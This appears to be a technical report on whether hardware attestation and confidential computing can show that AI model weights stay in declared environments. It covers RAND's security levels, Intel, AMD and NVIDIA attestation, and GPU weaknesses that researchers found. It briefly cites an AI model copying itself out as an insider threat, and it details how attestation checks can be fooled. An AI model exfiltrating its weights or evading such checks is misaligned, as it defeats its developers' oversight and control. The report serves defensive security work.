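# Hardware attestation and confidential computing as evidence that AI model weights stay in controlled environments

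## What weight custody means and who would check it

Weight custody means that every readable copy of an AI model's weights is in an environment that the model's developer has declared and controls. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who can read them can run the model. Developers of the strongest models say that they keep the weights where thieves and unauthorized staff cannot copy them. Outsiders who want to check this claim, such as customers, auditors, regulators, foreign governments and members of the public, mostly have to take the developer's word for it. Confidential computing and hardware attestation might give them better evidence. Processors with these features can run a program in an area of the machine that even the machine's owner cannot read, and can sign a statement identifying the program running there.

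### Why one copy is enough

Running a language model means multiplying its input by the weights in a long, fixed sequence of matrix operations, called the model's architecture. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular.

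Nearly everything expensive about a model is already in its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might infer it from the weights' structure. The thief can then run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage limits.

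Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed, and nobody can recall the copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

The size of the weights gives some protection, since moving terabytes takes time and leaves traces on a network. But RAND notes that a model can work decently with its weights rounded to four bits each, so a thief may not need the full-precision file. A trillion weights at four bits take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket drive.

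A developer can encrypt the weights on disk (encryption at rest) and on the network (encryption in transit), and RAND expects both even of a developer that defends only against opportunistic criminals. Neither protects the weights while the model is running, because the processor computes with their actual values and the machine has to decrypt them first. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. So on an ordinary server, the weights are readable in memory for as long as the model is answering users, and an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, can copy them.

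### The basic terms

Confidential computing addresses this gap by running the computation in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or change what runs in it. For example, if a company runs its payroll program in a TEE on a server rented from a cloud provider, a technician at the provider who dumps the server's memory gets only scrambled data and cannot watch the program with the usual debugging tools.

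The company still has to find out whether the technician started its own payroll program or a doctored one. For this it uses a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software and settings loaded into the TEE: a short string computed from the files, which comes out different if anyone alters a single character. Remote attestation is the procedure by which the hardware signs a statement of its measurements so that a distant party can check it. The company compares the hash in this signed statement, the attestation report, with the hash of the program it built, and sends the salary data only if the two agree. (Elsewhere the word has a looser sense. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an entry in a later security guide, applies it to assurances about a model's fairness or performance, and auditors write attestation letters. Neither involves a signature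 from a chip.)

All of this depends on a root of trust, the key or component that supports the rest of the evidence and that nobody can check by the same means. In the payroll example, it is the secret key that signs the hardware's reports. The company can confirm that a signature came from a recognised key, but it cannot tell from the signature whether someone has extracted that key, just as a border officer cannot tell from a passport whether someone at the issuing office sold blanks. A person who had extracted the key could sign reports for a machine with no protection at all, and those reports would pass.

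### The custody claim in five parts

A developer that offers attestation as proof that its weights are in custody is making five claims, any one of which can be false while the other four are true.

1. The machines holding the model are genuine and in protected mode. A server may have a chip with TEE features and run with them switched off, or in a debug mode that lets an operator look inside.
2. The decryption key goes only to such machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who may edit the rules for releasing the key can, in practice, decrypt the weights.
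3. The software on the machines does not let the weights out. A program that sent the weights to anyone who asked would still have a perfectly valid measurement.
4. This holds for every declared machine, all the time. An attestation report describes one machine, and a machine that passed in March may be running something else in April.
5. No readable copy exists anywhere else.

Attestation helps with these to very different degrees. It gives the most direct evidence about a machine's state and the identity of its software, and a developer can make the release of keys depend on attestation. It does not show that the software is harmless, because a hash identifies a program without describing what it does, so somebody has to read the code. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), an industry group, similarly warns that a TEE with remote attestation may not be sufficient without further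 controls on the program inside. To show that the protection covers all machines at all times, a developer needs a complete list of machines and ongoing attestation reports.

The absence of other copies is the hardest of the five to prove, because it concerns every computer outside the scheme, and no number of reports from protected machines can establish it. There are many places to look. RAND considers five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organisation. *Confidential Inference Systems* covers only inference, the running of a finished model, and warns that an insecure backup of the weights may defeat the whole arrangement.

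Custody does not require TEEs. A developer could keep its research copies on an isolated network in a guarded room and truthfully declare that they are there. An outsider would have to inspect the room or trust the developer, because no chip there produces evidence that can be checked remotely. The case for attested hardware is partly that it makes theft harder and partly that it produces such evidence, but hardware can provide one benefit without the other.

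### Two suspects

How much the evidence is worth depends on whom the outsider suspects.

One suspect is a thief who attacks the developer. RAND ranks such attackers on five levels, from amateurs to the priority operations of the most capable states, and treats disgruntled employees as a serious threat in the middle of the range. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, adds an AI model that tries to copy itself out, which it classes as an insider threat. The developer serves as verifier, checking the attestation reports, and as relying party, acting on the result by withholding the decryption key from a machine that fails. The developer and the outsider both want to stop the thief, so the developer has every reason to set up the check properly.

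The other suspect is a developer that overstates its protection, perhaps unknowingly, since a backup that an engineer made and forgot is enough to make the claim false. But here the suspect wrote the software, runs the service that releases the keys and chooses which machines the outsider sees. It can provide a thousand valid, accurate attestation reports while an unencrypted copy of the weights sits on a server it never mentioned.

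Confidential computing was built to protect a tenant from the operator of the machine, which doesn't quite match either suspect. The consortium's general threat model, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, concerns a platform's owner or operator, or an intruder who has taken the platform over. It aims to make reading the contents of a TEE not worth the attempt. AI inference usually involves a model owner, a user with private data and a cloud provider, none of whom wants to trust the other two. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* specifies that staff with privileged access to the platform should not be able to see weights, keys or decrypted memory through normal platform control. It explicitly leaves out malicious programs supplied by the model provider, a compromised administrator of attestation or key release, side channels (leaks through such things as timing) and physical attack.

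TEEs are reasonably well suited to preventing weight theft. A hacker who takes over the host machine, or an employee who administers it, has the same access as the untrusted operator, so the TEE blocks both. It does much less against a thief who bribes the person in charge of the keys or physically tampers with the server.

The fit is poor for the overstating developer, because NVIDIA's list of exclusions includes the model provider. If the developer also owns the data centre, tenant and operator are the same company, and the attestation reports pass from one of its departments to another. An outsider gains from the reports only by becoming a relying party, which means checking them itself, forming its own view of what the measured software does, and having independent grounds for believing the list of machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that, for the most dangerous models, a developer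 may wish to keep the weights in protected hardware from the start of training, so that it has no direct access to them. This would restore the fit, but they treat the design of such training as beyond the scope of their paper.

### What RAND asks of confidential computing

RAND's 2024 study is the usual reference for how strongly to protect weights. Its researchers interviewed about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by the world's leading cyber-capable institutions, which the top states can mount more than a hundred times a year. A system at SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most of their top-priority operations. The experts disagreed widely about what SL4 and SL5 require, but overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic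 step for protecting weights. In mid-2024, RAND described the technology as nascent and not ready for production.

RAND first includes confidential computing at SL4, with the qualification "when available" and three conditions. First, the TEE must protect against physical attacks. RAND noted that the versions then available for GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) lacked this protection. Second, the weights must be encrypted with a key that is generated inside the TEE and stored nowhere else. Third, the TEE may run only signed code that its operators have specified in advance and audited. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs the model's response, and it must have no way to output the weights or the key.

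Most organisations keep encryption keys in a key management service run by their cloud provider or on a machine of their own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's wording of the condition on the key effectively rules out both and requires the service to run inside the TEE itself. If a developer complied, none of its employees could hand the key to anyone. The condition still does not cover the readable file that existed before encryption, unless the weights never left protected hardware.

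SL5 keeps these requirements and offers two ways to store the weights. One is a completely isolated network that lets out no more than 50 gigabytes of data of any kind per month. The other is a new kind of device, modelled on the hardware security modules that banks and certificate authorities use to hold secret keys. It would hold the weights themselves, allow only inference and a restricted form of further training, and enforce those limits in hardware. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

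The three conditions cover the machines, the key and the software in the five-part claim. RAND handles stray copies mainly through rules for staff, which begin at SL3: the developer keeps the weights in a few central places, several people must approve each full copy, no more than twenty people may make one, and the developer records every instance. These rules should make theft much harder, but an outsider cannot check remotely whether anyone follows them. RAND did not set out to solve that problem. It wrote its measures for developers' own security teams and says its levels are not a compliance regime.

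The requirements have not changed since. RAND's June 2024 revision only added acknowledgments, corrected formatting and extended the appendix on methods of attack. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers protecting research techniques. It describes its new levels as extending the 2024 framework "rather than replacing it" and renames the old ones WSL1 to WSL5, with a W for weights.

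The closest thing to an update comes from outside RAND. Thiergart and colleagues released version 0.1 of their work in March 2026. They use the SL5 label and call for AI chips that have their own root of trust, produce their own attestation, can deny the host computer access and resist tampering. They find that current commercial products fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, for example, the isolation of the chip's memory still depends on a TEE in the server's main processor. They add that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, a gap RAND had noted in GPUs two years earlier.

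## How a processor proves what software it is running

Each attestation report covers one machine, so an outsider who wants evidence about a thousand servers needs a thousand successful exchanges. The exchange follows the same outline whoever made the chip. The usual vocabulary for it comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind most internet standards. The document describes the parties and what passes between them, but leaves the message formats to others.

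### Who checks whom

The attester is the machine that has to prove its state. It produces evidence, which the verifier checks against endorsements and reference values from other sources. An endorsement is a signed statement, usually from the chip's manufacturer, that a certain key belongs to its hardware. Reference values are the measurements expected from approved software. The relying party then acts on the verifier's verdict.

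A developer that checks its own servers also supplies the reference values. An outsider that takes over as verifier still depends on the developer for those values, unless it can determine for itself which software they represent.

Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish two routes the evidence can take. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier it trusts. In the passport model, the attester sends the evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result and shows that result to anyone who asks. An outsider who receives only the signed result can't see the measurements behind it, and has to trust the verifier's policy as well as its honesty.

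### Launching and measuring a virtual machine

Cloud servers usually run many virtual machines (VMs) at once. A program called the hypervisor starts them and allots their memory, and it can normally read everything inside them. A confidential VM is a whole VM run as a TEE, which blocks the hypervisor's access to its contents. The steps below follow Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), as described in *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), a review based on Intel's public documentation and source code.

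To start a confidential VM, the hypervisor sends a request to the TDX Module, Intel software that runs in a processor mode the hypervisor cannot access. The memory encryption hardware then generates a random key for this VM alone, uses it to encrypt the VM's private memory, and never exposes it outside the hardware. A program outside the protected mode that tries to read this memory gets zeros instead of the encrypted data, because changes in the encrypted data would reveal when the contents change. The hypervisor can still overwrite private memory, but the hardware detects the damage when the VM next reads that location, and the module then shuts the VM down.

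Part of the VM's memory stays shared with the hypervisor, since network and disk traffic has to pass through shared memory. The software inside the VM chooses what goes there. If it put unencrypted weights in shared memory, the hypervisor could read them.

The measuring happens while the VM loads. The hypervisor copies in the first pages of memory, and the TDX Module computes a running hash over their addresses and contents. If the hypervisor alters a page, leaves one out or skips the measurement of one, the final hash comes out different. The module then freezes the result. These first pages hold only the VM's virtual firmware, the code that starts everything else, so TDX has four more registers for what comes later. They begin at zero, and software inside the VM can change them in only one way:

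new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

Here SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 48-byte output, and ‖ means the two values are joined end to end. Nobody can set a register to a chosen value, so the VM has to record the same components in the same order to reach the expected value.

| Register | What it records |
|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR0 | The firmware's data and settings |
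| RTMR1 | Operating system kernel, its start-up files and parameters |
| RTMR2 | Application software |
| RTMR3 | Free for whoever runs the workload |

Each layer measures the next by recording its hash before starting it. A malicious kernel could record a false hash for the application it loads, but it cannot undo the firmware's earlier record of the kernel's own hash. The bottom layer is the weak point because no earlier layer measured it. It is a root of trust, which the verifier accepts based on an endorsement.

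These registers identify the program that runs a model but not necessarily the model. Weights are usually loaded as data after start-up, so they appear in the attestation report only if the program hashes the weight file and records the result. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes such a measurement for public agencies, so that an appeal board could confirm which model scored an application without seeing the model's weights.

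### Getting a fresh, signed report

An operator could save a good signed report and show it again later, so the verifier first sends a nonce, a random number that it uses once. Software in the VM passes the nonce to the TDX Module, which writes it into a 64-byte field of the report and adds the register values. The processor adds its firmware version and seals the report with a code computed from a secret key inside the chip.

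At this stage only the same machine can check the report, because checking the code requires the secret key. To let a remote party check it, TDX relies on SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program in a TEE called an enclave. An Intel enclave on the server, the Quoting Enclave, has the processor confirm the code and then signs the report with its own attestation key. Intel calls the result a quote, and anyone with the matching public key can check its signature.

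The nonce shows only when the report was signed. If the verifier sends it at 10:00:00 and gets the signed report back at 10:00:02, the signing took place within those two seconds. The measurements in the report may be much older, because they record what the VM loaded when it started, perhaps in January. Birkholz and colleagues note that a nonce does not show whether a value was created when the attester collected it or earlier. They also describe two alternatives to nonces, signed timestamps and identifiers that a central service sends out at intervals, but timestamps need a reliable clock, which many TEEs lack.

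A fresh nonce does not prevent a relay attack, in which the operator of a compromised server passes the verifier's nonce to a properly protected machine and returns that machine's report as its own. The VM can defend against this by tying the report to the connection. It generates a key pair, puts a hash of the public key into the 64-byte field, and keeps the private key in its protected memory. If the verifier encrypts everything to that public key, only the VM that the report describes can read it, whoever passes the messages along. To guard against both replay and relay, the VM can put a hash of the nonce and the public key together into the field.

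### Three ways to certify the signing key

A signature is useful only if the verifier has reason to believe that the signing key sits inside real hardware. Intel, AMD and Amazon Web Services (AWS) provide this assurance in different ways.

Intel certifies the attestation key in two stages, described in the specification of its quoting software (Intel, 2023). The Quoting Enclave generates the key, so Intel never handles the private half. It sends the public half to a second Intel enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which confirms that the request came from a Quoting Enclave on the same machine. The second enclave then signs the public half with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which it derives from secrets in the processor and which only enclaves signed by Intel can reach. Intel publishes a certificate for each PCK, so a verifier can follow the signatures from the quote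 through the attestation key and the PCK to Intel's root certificate. Each PCK belongs to a particular firmware level, and a server can derive the key only for its own level or a lower one, so the certificate establishes a minimum firmware version.

The specification allows Quoting Enclaves from other authorities, in which case the trust no longer depends on Intel. Intel's current list of TDX documents includes a quoting extension for the TDX module, so this division of work between the enclaves may change.

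AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, does not use enclaves. A small security processor inside the chip measures the VM at launch, then builds and signs the report. It derives the signing key from a secret unique to the chip and from the chip's firmware version, so a chip with old firmware cannot produce the key for a newer version. AMD issues a certificate for each combination of chip and firmware version. This design has fewer parts to check than Intel's two stages, but the report has only one launch measurement and no counterpart to Intel's registers for later measurements. An operator who wants the report to cover the kernel has to place the kernel's hash in the VM's initial memory or add another measuring component, such as a virtual security chip.

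An AWS Nitro Enclave is an isolated VM that a customer splits off from its own virtual server in Amazon's cloud. It has no disk and no outside network connection. Amazon's hypervisor isolates it, measures its software and signs the report, and the certificates lead up to an Amazon root. Intel and AMD designed their systems to keep the hypervisor out, but the verifier of a Nitro Enclave has to trust it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state in general terms that a cloud provider must guarantee that the root of trust's private key has not leaked and that the measurements it signs are correct.

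All three designs can give a customer useful evidence about a rented machine. They differ more in what they offer an outsider who doubts the company running the data centre. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the signature depends on a key that a separate company certified, even if the developer owns the servers. With Nitro, Amazon both runs the machines and signs the reports about them, so an outsider checking on one of Amazon's own models would have to trust Amazon.

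### Checking one report

A verifier needs some current data. For TDX, this is mainly Intel's certificates, Intel's lists of revoked certificates, and a table of firmware levels with their known problems. Anyone can do the checking, and they can use a local copy of the data. Intel currently sets the data to expire 30 days after download, so a verifier that keeps its copy for the full period could keep accepting a chip for weeks after Intel revoked its certificate.

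Suppose an auditor wants to check a server where a developer runs a model. The auditor sends the nonce 7c1e, expects the virtual firmware to hash to a41f, the kernel to 5b20 and the application to e973, and knows that the processor's current firmware level is 8. (Real nonces are longer, and real hashes here have 96 characters.) The table shows four reports the auditor might receive.

| Field | Accepted | Old nonce | Debug on | Unknown program |
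|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 7c1e | 02b9 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Debug flag | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Processor firmware level | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Virtual firmware hash | a41f | a41f | a41f | a41f |
| Kernel hash | 5b20 | 5b20 | 5b20 | 5b20 |
| Application hash | e973 | e973 | e973 | 19d4 |
| Signatures and certificates | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |

The auditor checks each report in this order:

1. It follows the certificates from Intel's root, which it already holds, down to the server's PCK, and looks for each of them on the revocation lists.
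2. It confirms that the PCK signed the attestation key, and that the Quoting Enclave is a version Intel recognises.
3. It checks the attestation key's signature over the report. Until this point, the fields could be anyone's invention.
4. It compares the firmware level with Intel's table.
5. It compares the nonce with the one it sent.
6. It checks that the debug flag is zero.
7. It compares the three hashes with the values it expects.

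Intel provides a library that carries out the first four steps. The specification leaves the remaining three to the verifier, so a server running the wrong program can pass the library's checks. The library returns more than a yes or no, because a quote may have a sound signature while the server lacks recent security updates. Intel lets the verifier accept such a server for a grace period, or accept it if it has certain patches, so two careful verifiers can reach different verdicts on the same quote. In an advisory of 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw in the library, rated medium, that could make it return too little detail for a customer's security check.

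The first report in the table passes every step, and the other three all get through the library.

The report with the old nonce fails at step 5. It is a real report from a properly protected machine, but it answers an earlier challenge. The operator may have recorded it last week, before loading different software, or a network fault may have delivered an old message. The auditor cannot tell which happened, and so sends a new nonce.

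The report with debug on has the right nonce and hashes. The debug flag is a VM setting that the hashes don't cover, so turning it on leaves them unchanged. But in debug mode the host can inspect the VM, and under Intel's specification, verifiers should not trust such a VM with real secrets. A verifier that skipped step 6 and compared only hashes would miss that debug mode was on. On Nitro, an enclave in debug mode gets a report with zeros for its measurements, so comparing hashes is enough to detect it.

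The report with the unknown program fails at step 7 because 19d4 is not on the auditor's list. The developer may have fixed a spelling mistake in an error message, or added a function that copies the weights to another server. The auditor can't tell from the hash how much changed, so it has to reject the report in either case until somebody explains the new value. In practice, the developer has to supply new reference values with every release, and the check becomes a formality if the auditor adds them to its list without looking at the software.

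### How far the accepted report goes

The auditor can conclude from the accepted report that a processor with a key certified by Intel, at firmware level 8 or above, was running a confidential VM with debugging off. The auditor can also conclude that this VM had started from software with the three expected hashes, and that the report was signed after the auditor sent its nonce. These conclusions assume that nobody has extracted the certified key from the chip.

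Attestation does not show whether the software is safe. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "(for some value of "good")", and the verifier decides what counts as good. Similarly, Bicakci writes that in grant evaluation, attestation can confirm which model and rubric the agency used but not whether the model's judgments were fair.

The report also does not rule out a break-in after launch. An intruder who exploits a bug in the running program can take control of it in memory without loading anything that the VM would measure, and the next report will have the same hashes, even with a new nonce. *SinClave* (2023), a paper on attestation for SGX, explains that a quote shows an enclave as it was when it started, and that the verifier cannot observe what the enclave changes afterwards. TDX's later registers help only in part, because the software inside the VM has to record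 its own changes, and an intruder who controls that software has no reason to record them. Requesting reports more often catches a restart with different software, but not a takeover of the software already running.

The report also does not include the machine's location, so an identical server in someone's garage would produce an equally valid report. Intel's verification data can include an identifier for the server, which lets an auditor recognise the same machine twice or check it against the developer's list of declared machines. Birkholz and colleagues warn against relying on the manufacturer's endorsement alone when only certain devices should qualify, since someone with physical possession of a machine can attack it in ways that a remote intruder cannot.

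This evidence covers the main processor and its attached memory. GPUs hold the weights in their own memory, so they must produce their own reports.

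## Extending the protected area to GPUs and other accelerators

GPUs and other accelerators are chips that do a model's matrix arithmetic. The server's main processor loads the weights, transfers them to the accelerator, and then mostly passes prompts in and answers out. An accelerator has to hold the weights unencrypted to compute with them, so its memory needs protection as much as the processor's does.

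The connection between processor and GPU is also a weak point. It usually runs over PCIe, a standard bus inside the server, and anyone who controls the host machine may be able to intercept the traffic. Before GPUs had their own protection, researchers showed that they could reconstruct deep learning models by listening in on the memory and PCIe buses.

NVIDIA's H100, from its Hopper generation, was the first GPU sold with confidential computing. NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the protection works, and most of the software is closed. To work out the rest, Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls made by the closed ones, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They describe this work in a 2026 conference paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

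### How an H100 joins the protected area

The H100 can provide this protection only when a confidential VM on an Intel or AMD processor controls it. The aim is to join the VM's private memory and the GPU's memory into one protected area. Three small processors inside the GPU carry out most of the steps this requires.

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware that runs next.
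- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the VM.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) sets up the protected memory, decrypts some incoming data and wipes memory after use. According to NVIDIA's patents, it also produces the attestation report. A talk at NVIDIA's 2023 developer conference gave that job to the FSP, but Gu and colleagues consider the difference harmless, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

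Once the GSP is running, it performs a key exchange with the NVIDIA driver in the confidential VM, using the industry protocol SPDM. The two sides derive 44 session keys from the resulting shared secret, each for a particular engine and purpose. Thirty-two of them belong to the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. An H100 has eight logical copy engines, and each has separate keys for each direction of transfer and for ordinary and privileged software.

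The GPU reserves most of its memory, for instance around 90%, as the Compute Protected Region, and a firewall stops the host from reading it. Once a compute engine has used this region, it can no longer reach memory outside it. Data leaves through a copy engine, which encrypts it.

The region itself is not encrypted. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the conference paper, explains that NVIDIA relies on access control alone for this memory. *Mind the Trust Gap*, a Stanford blog post by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, instead describes all code and data on the GPU as encrypted. The memory sits in the same package as the GPU's cores, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the package and probes the wiring. Main-processor TEEs, by contrast, encrypt their memory, which sits on separate modules.

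If everything works as intended, the weights take the following route:

1. The confidential VM decrypts the weight file in its private memory.
2. It encrypts the weights again with a session key and puts them in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can read.
3. A copy engine fetches the encrypted weights over PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into the protected region.

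The weights must pass through the staging buffer because the GPU cannot read the VM's private memory directly. The host can access them there, but only in encrypted form.

### The GPU's own attestation report

The VM needs to verify that it is sending the weights to a real H100 in protected mode. NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the Device Identity Key, into every GPU during manufacture. At start-up the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the Attestation Key, which it uses to sign its reports. The Device Identity Key signs the Attestation Key's certificate, and further certificates link the Device Identity Key to NVIDIA's root certificate.

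The check resembles the one for Intel's quotes. A verifier in the confidential VM collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, since a compromised driver could supply a false one, and uses an online NVIDIA service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the others. It then fetches the report, which has 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration setting. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values downloaded from NVIDIA. If they match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

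NVIDIA supplies the reference values, so an outsider does not need to get them from the developer, as it must for the software in the VM. But the hashed firmware is mostly closed-source, so relying on the comparison means trusting NVIDIA. The GPU's report also does not identify the AI model, and that evidence still has to come from the VM.

A verifier needs reports from both the VM and the GPU. The VM holds the weights before the GPU does and can configure the GPU fully, so a compromised VM defeats the GPU's protection even if the GPU's own report is valid. NVIDIA offers a remote service that checks the GPU's report together with the measurements from the Intel or AMD processor. Once the VM has passed, its operator can send it secrets such as the key to the weights. An outsider who relies on this service trusts NVIDIA's result, as in the passport model. If the verifier runs inside the VM,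 the outsider must confirm from the VM's measurements that the verifier performs the check.

Valid reports from a processor and a GPU also do not prove that the two are in the same server, so the verifier has to rule out a GPU report taken from another machine. NVIDIA describes the check as typically happening once, at start-up, so the combined evidence becomes outdated just as a processor's report does.

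### What the experiments found

Gu and colleagues tested the protection on a server that had two AMD processors, with SEV-SNP enabled, and eight 80-gigabyte H100s. The server's software did not yet support confidential computing across several GPUs, so they gave each confidential VM one GPU. One VM ran Red Hat Enterprise Linux with version 550 of NVIDIA's driver, and the other ran Ubuntu with version 570.

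They first tested the firewall by acting as a hostile host. A GPU's control registers are small storage cells that hold its settings and status, and the host can normally access them over PCIe. A scanning program read the whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time. With protection off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With protection on, only 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, did, while 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned an error. NVIDIA does not document what most registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether those 1,042 matter and asked NVIDIA to explain them.

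They then examined six routes by which data crosses between the VM and the GPU.

| Route | Experiment | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Intercepted the commands and read the shared memory from the hypervisor | Command headers and queue pointers; the contents are encrypted |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Timed all 4,394 transfers in one VM's lifetime | Transfers of 4,096 bytes take visibly longer than those of 256 bytes or less |
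| Memory faults | Triggered faults on purpose | A pointer that moves with each new fault |
| Unified memory, an address space shared by processor and GPU | Traced the driver's steps | Queue pointers and completion signals of one SEC2 channel |
| Memory wiping | Traced the signed wipe commands | The commands and their completion signals |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs | Ran a test program and intercepted its encryption calls | Unknown |

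The most serious confirmed weakness is in the driver commands. The host can easily find the command queue by searching shared memory for a table that begins with its own address. Changing the queue pointers might then let the host make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, though encryption still prevents it from writing its own. Similarly, the GPU rejects commands in the unified memory queue that lack a valid signature.

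SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so the host can alter the signals that mark a memory wipe as finished. Wiping keeps one customer's data from the next user of the GPU. The researchers list this weakness but do not use it to recover any leftover data.

The researchers reported all these findings to NVIDIA's security team. They recommend encrypting the exposed headers, pointers and signals and hiding the timing differences.

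None of the five routes with known results exposed any weights, but the route the weights take is unresolved. CUDA moves them into the GPU, and its main components are closed-source, so the researchers could see it collect the right session keys but could not follow the transfer. The description above of how the weights travel therefore rests partly on what they call "reasoned speculation." Their account is plausible, because the whole design would be pointless if CUDA sent weights unencrypted. A direct test would be to load a file of known numbers and search the shared memory for them, though not finding them would be evidence only about that version of the software.

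### Models too large for one GPU

A model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights must be split across at least thirteen of them. GPUs in a server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, which runs through separate switch chips. These links mainly carry intermediate results while a model answers users, but they also carry weights if the software copies them from one GPU to another.

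On Hopper, a mode called Protected PCIe lets one confidential VM use several H100s and encrypts traffic between those GPUs and the CPU. It leaves NVLink, which connects the GPUs to each other, unencrypted for speed, so someone who could tap the links or switches might read or alter the data passing between GPUs. Tapping them takes more than administrator rights on the host, but the same person might well be able to tap PCIe, which NVIDIA does protect.

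NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink and supports confidential computing across up to eight GPUs on HGX B200 and B300 servers. The Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat, a press source describing a vendor's product, calls it the first rack-scale platform to provide confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink, and reports that it encrypts every bus among them. The published experiments on the H100 provide little evidence about whether the rack's links leak the same kinds of detail around the encrypted data.

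More GPUs also mean more evidence to check. If a model is spread over 72 GPUs and one is not in protected mode, that GPU's share of the weights is exposed. Stealing one share wouldn't give anyone a working model, but the developer could no longer truthfully claim that every readable copy of the weights is in a controlled environment. An outsider therefore needs a result for each GPU, or a combined result from a service it trusts to have checked them all.

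### The cost in speed

Protection would be of little use for large models if it made them much slower. Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at normal speed because the GPU computes on unencrypted data. The extra work comes from encrypting and decrypting everything that passes between the processor and the GPU, including the instructions that start each computation.

Short GPU jobs slow down the most in relative terms because much of the overhead is fixed. If protection adds 10 microseconds to each launch, a job that computes for 20 microseconds takes 50% longer, while one that computes for 2,000 microseconds takes 0.5% longer. Larger models and longer prompts keep the GPU busy for longer per launch, so their relative overhead is lower.

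The published measurements fit this pattern. NVIDIA tested Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, on its own B300 hardware with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Biderman and colleagues tested smaller models on a single H100 rented in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

| Who measured | Model size (weights) | Conditions | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 397 billion | Prompts of 1,024 tokens | 2.0% to 7.5% less output per GPU |
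| NVIDIA | 397 billion | Prompts of 8,192 tokens | 1.0% to 3.6% less output per GPU |
| Biderman and colleagues | 3 billion | 4 to 16 requests at a time | About 28.5% slower |
| Biderman and colleagues | 8 billion | 4 to 16 requests at a time | About 4.6% slower |
| Biderman and colleagues | 32 billion | Prompts of 256 tokens, average over batch sizes | 0.3% fewer requests per second |

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, while the results in its table range from 92.5% to 99%. The company also tuned the test software to avoid delays that protection would cause, so an untuned system may lose more performance. The Stanford figures are independent, but the largest model they cover has less than a tenth as many weights as NVIDIA's. Biderman and colleagues also found that the performance loss rose significantly with 32 or more requests at a time, and that checking the processor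 and GPU took two to six seconds at the start of each chat.

A loss of a few per cent therefore seems a fair estimate for a large model, though no independent measurement here covers a model of frontier size. A developer that needs 100,000 GPUs to serve its users would still have to pay for about 5,300 more to make up for a 5% loss.

Trusted I/O, a set of standards that lets a GPU that has passed attestation read a confidential VM's private memory directly, could reduce some of the overhead. The hardware would encrypt the PCIe link, so software would no longer have to encrypt data for a staging buffer and would have fewer chances to leave data unprotected by mistake. Support is incomplete. Linux gained its first version of the link encryption in February 2026, and according to the notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers.

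### Accelerators without built-in protection

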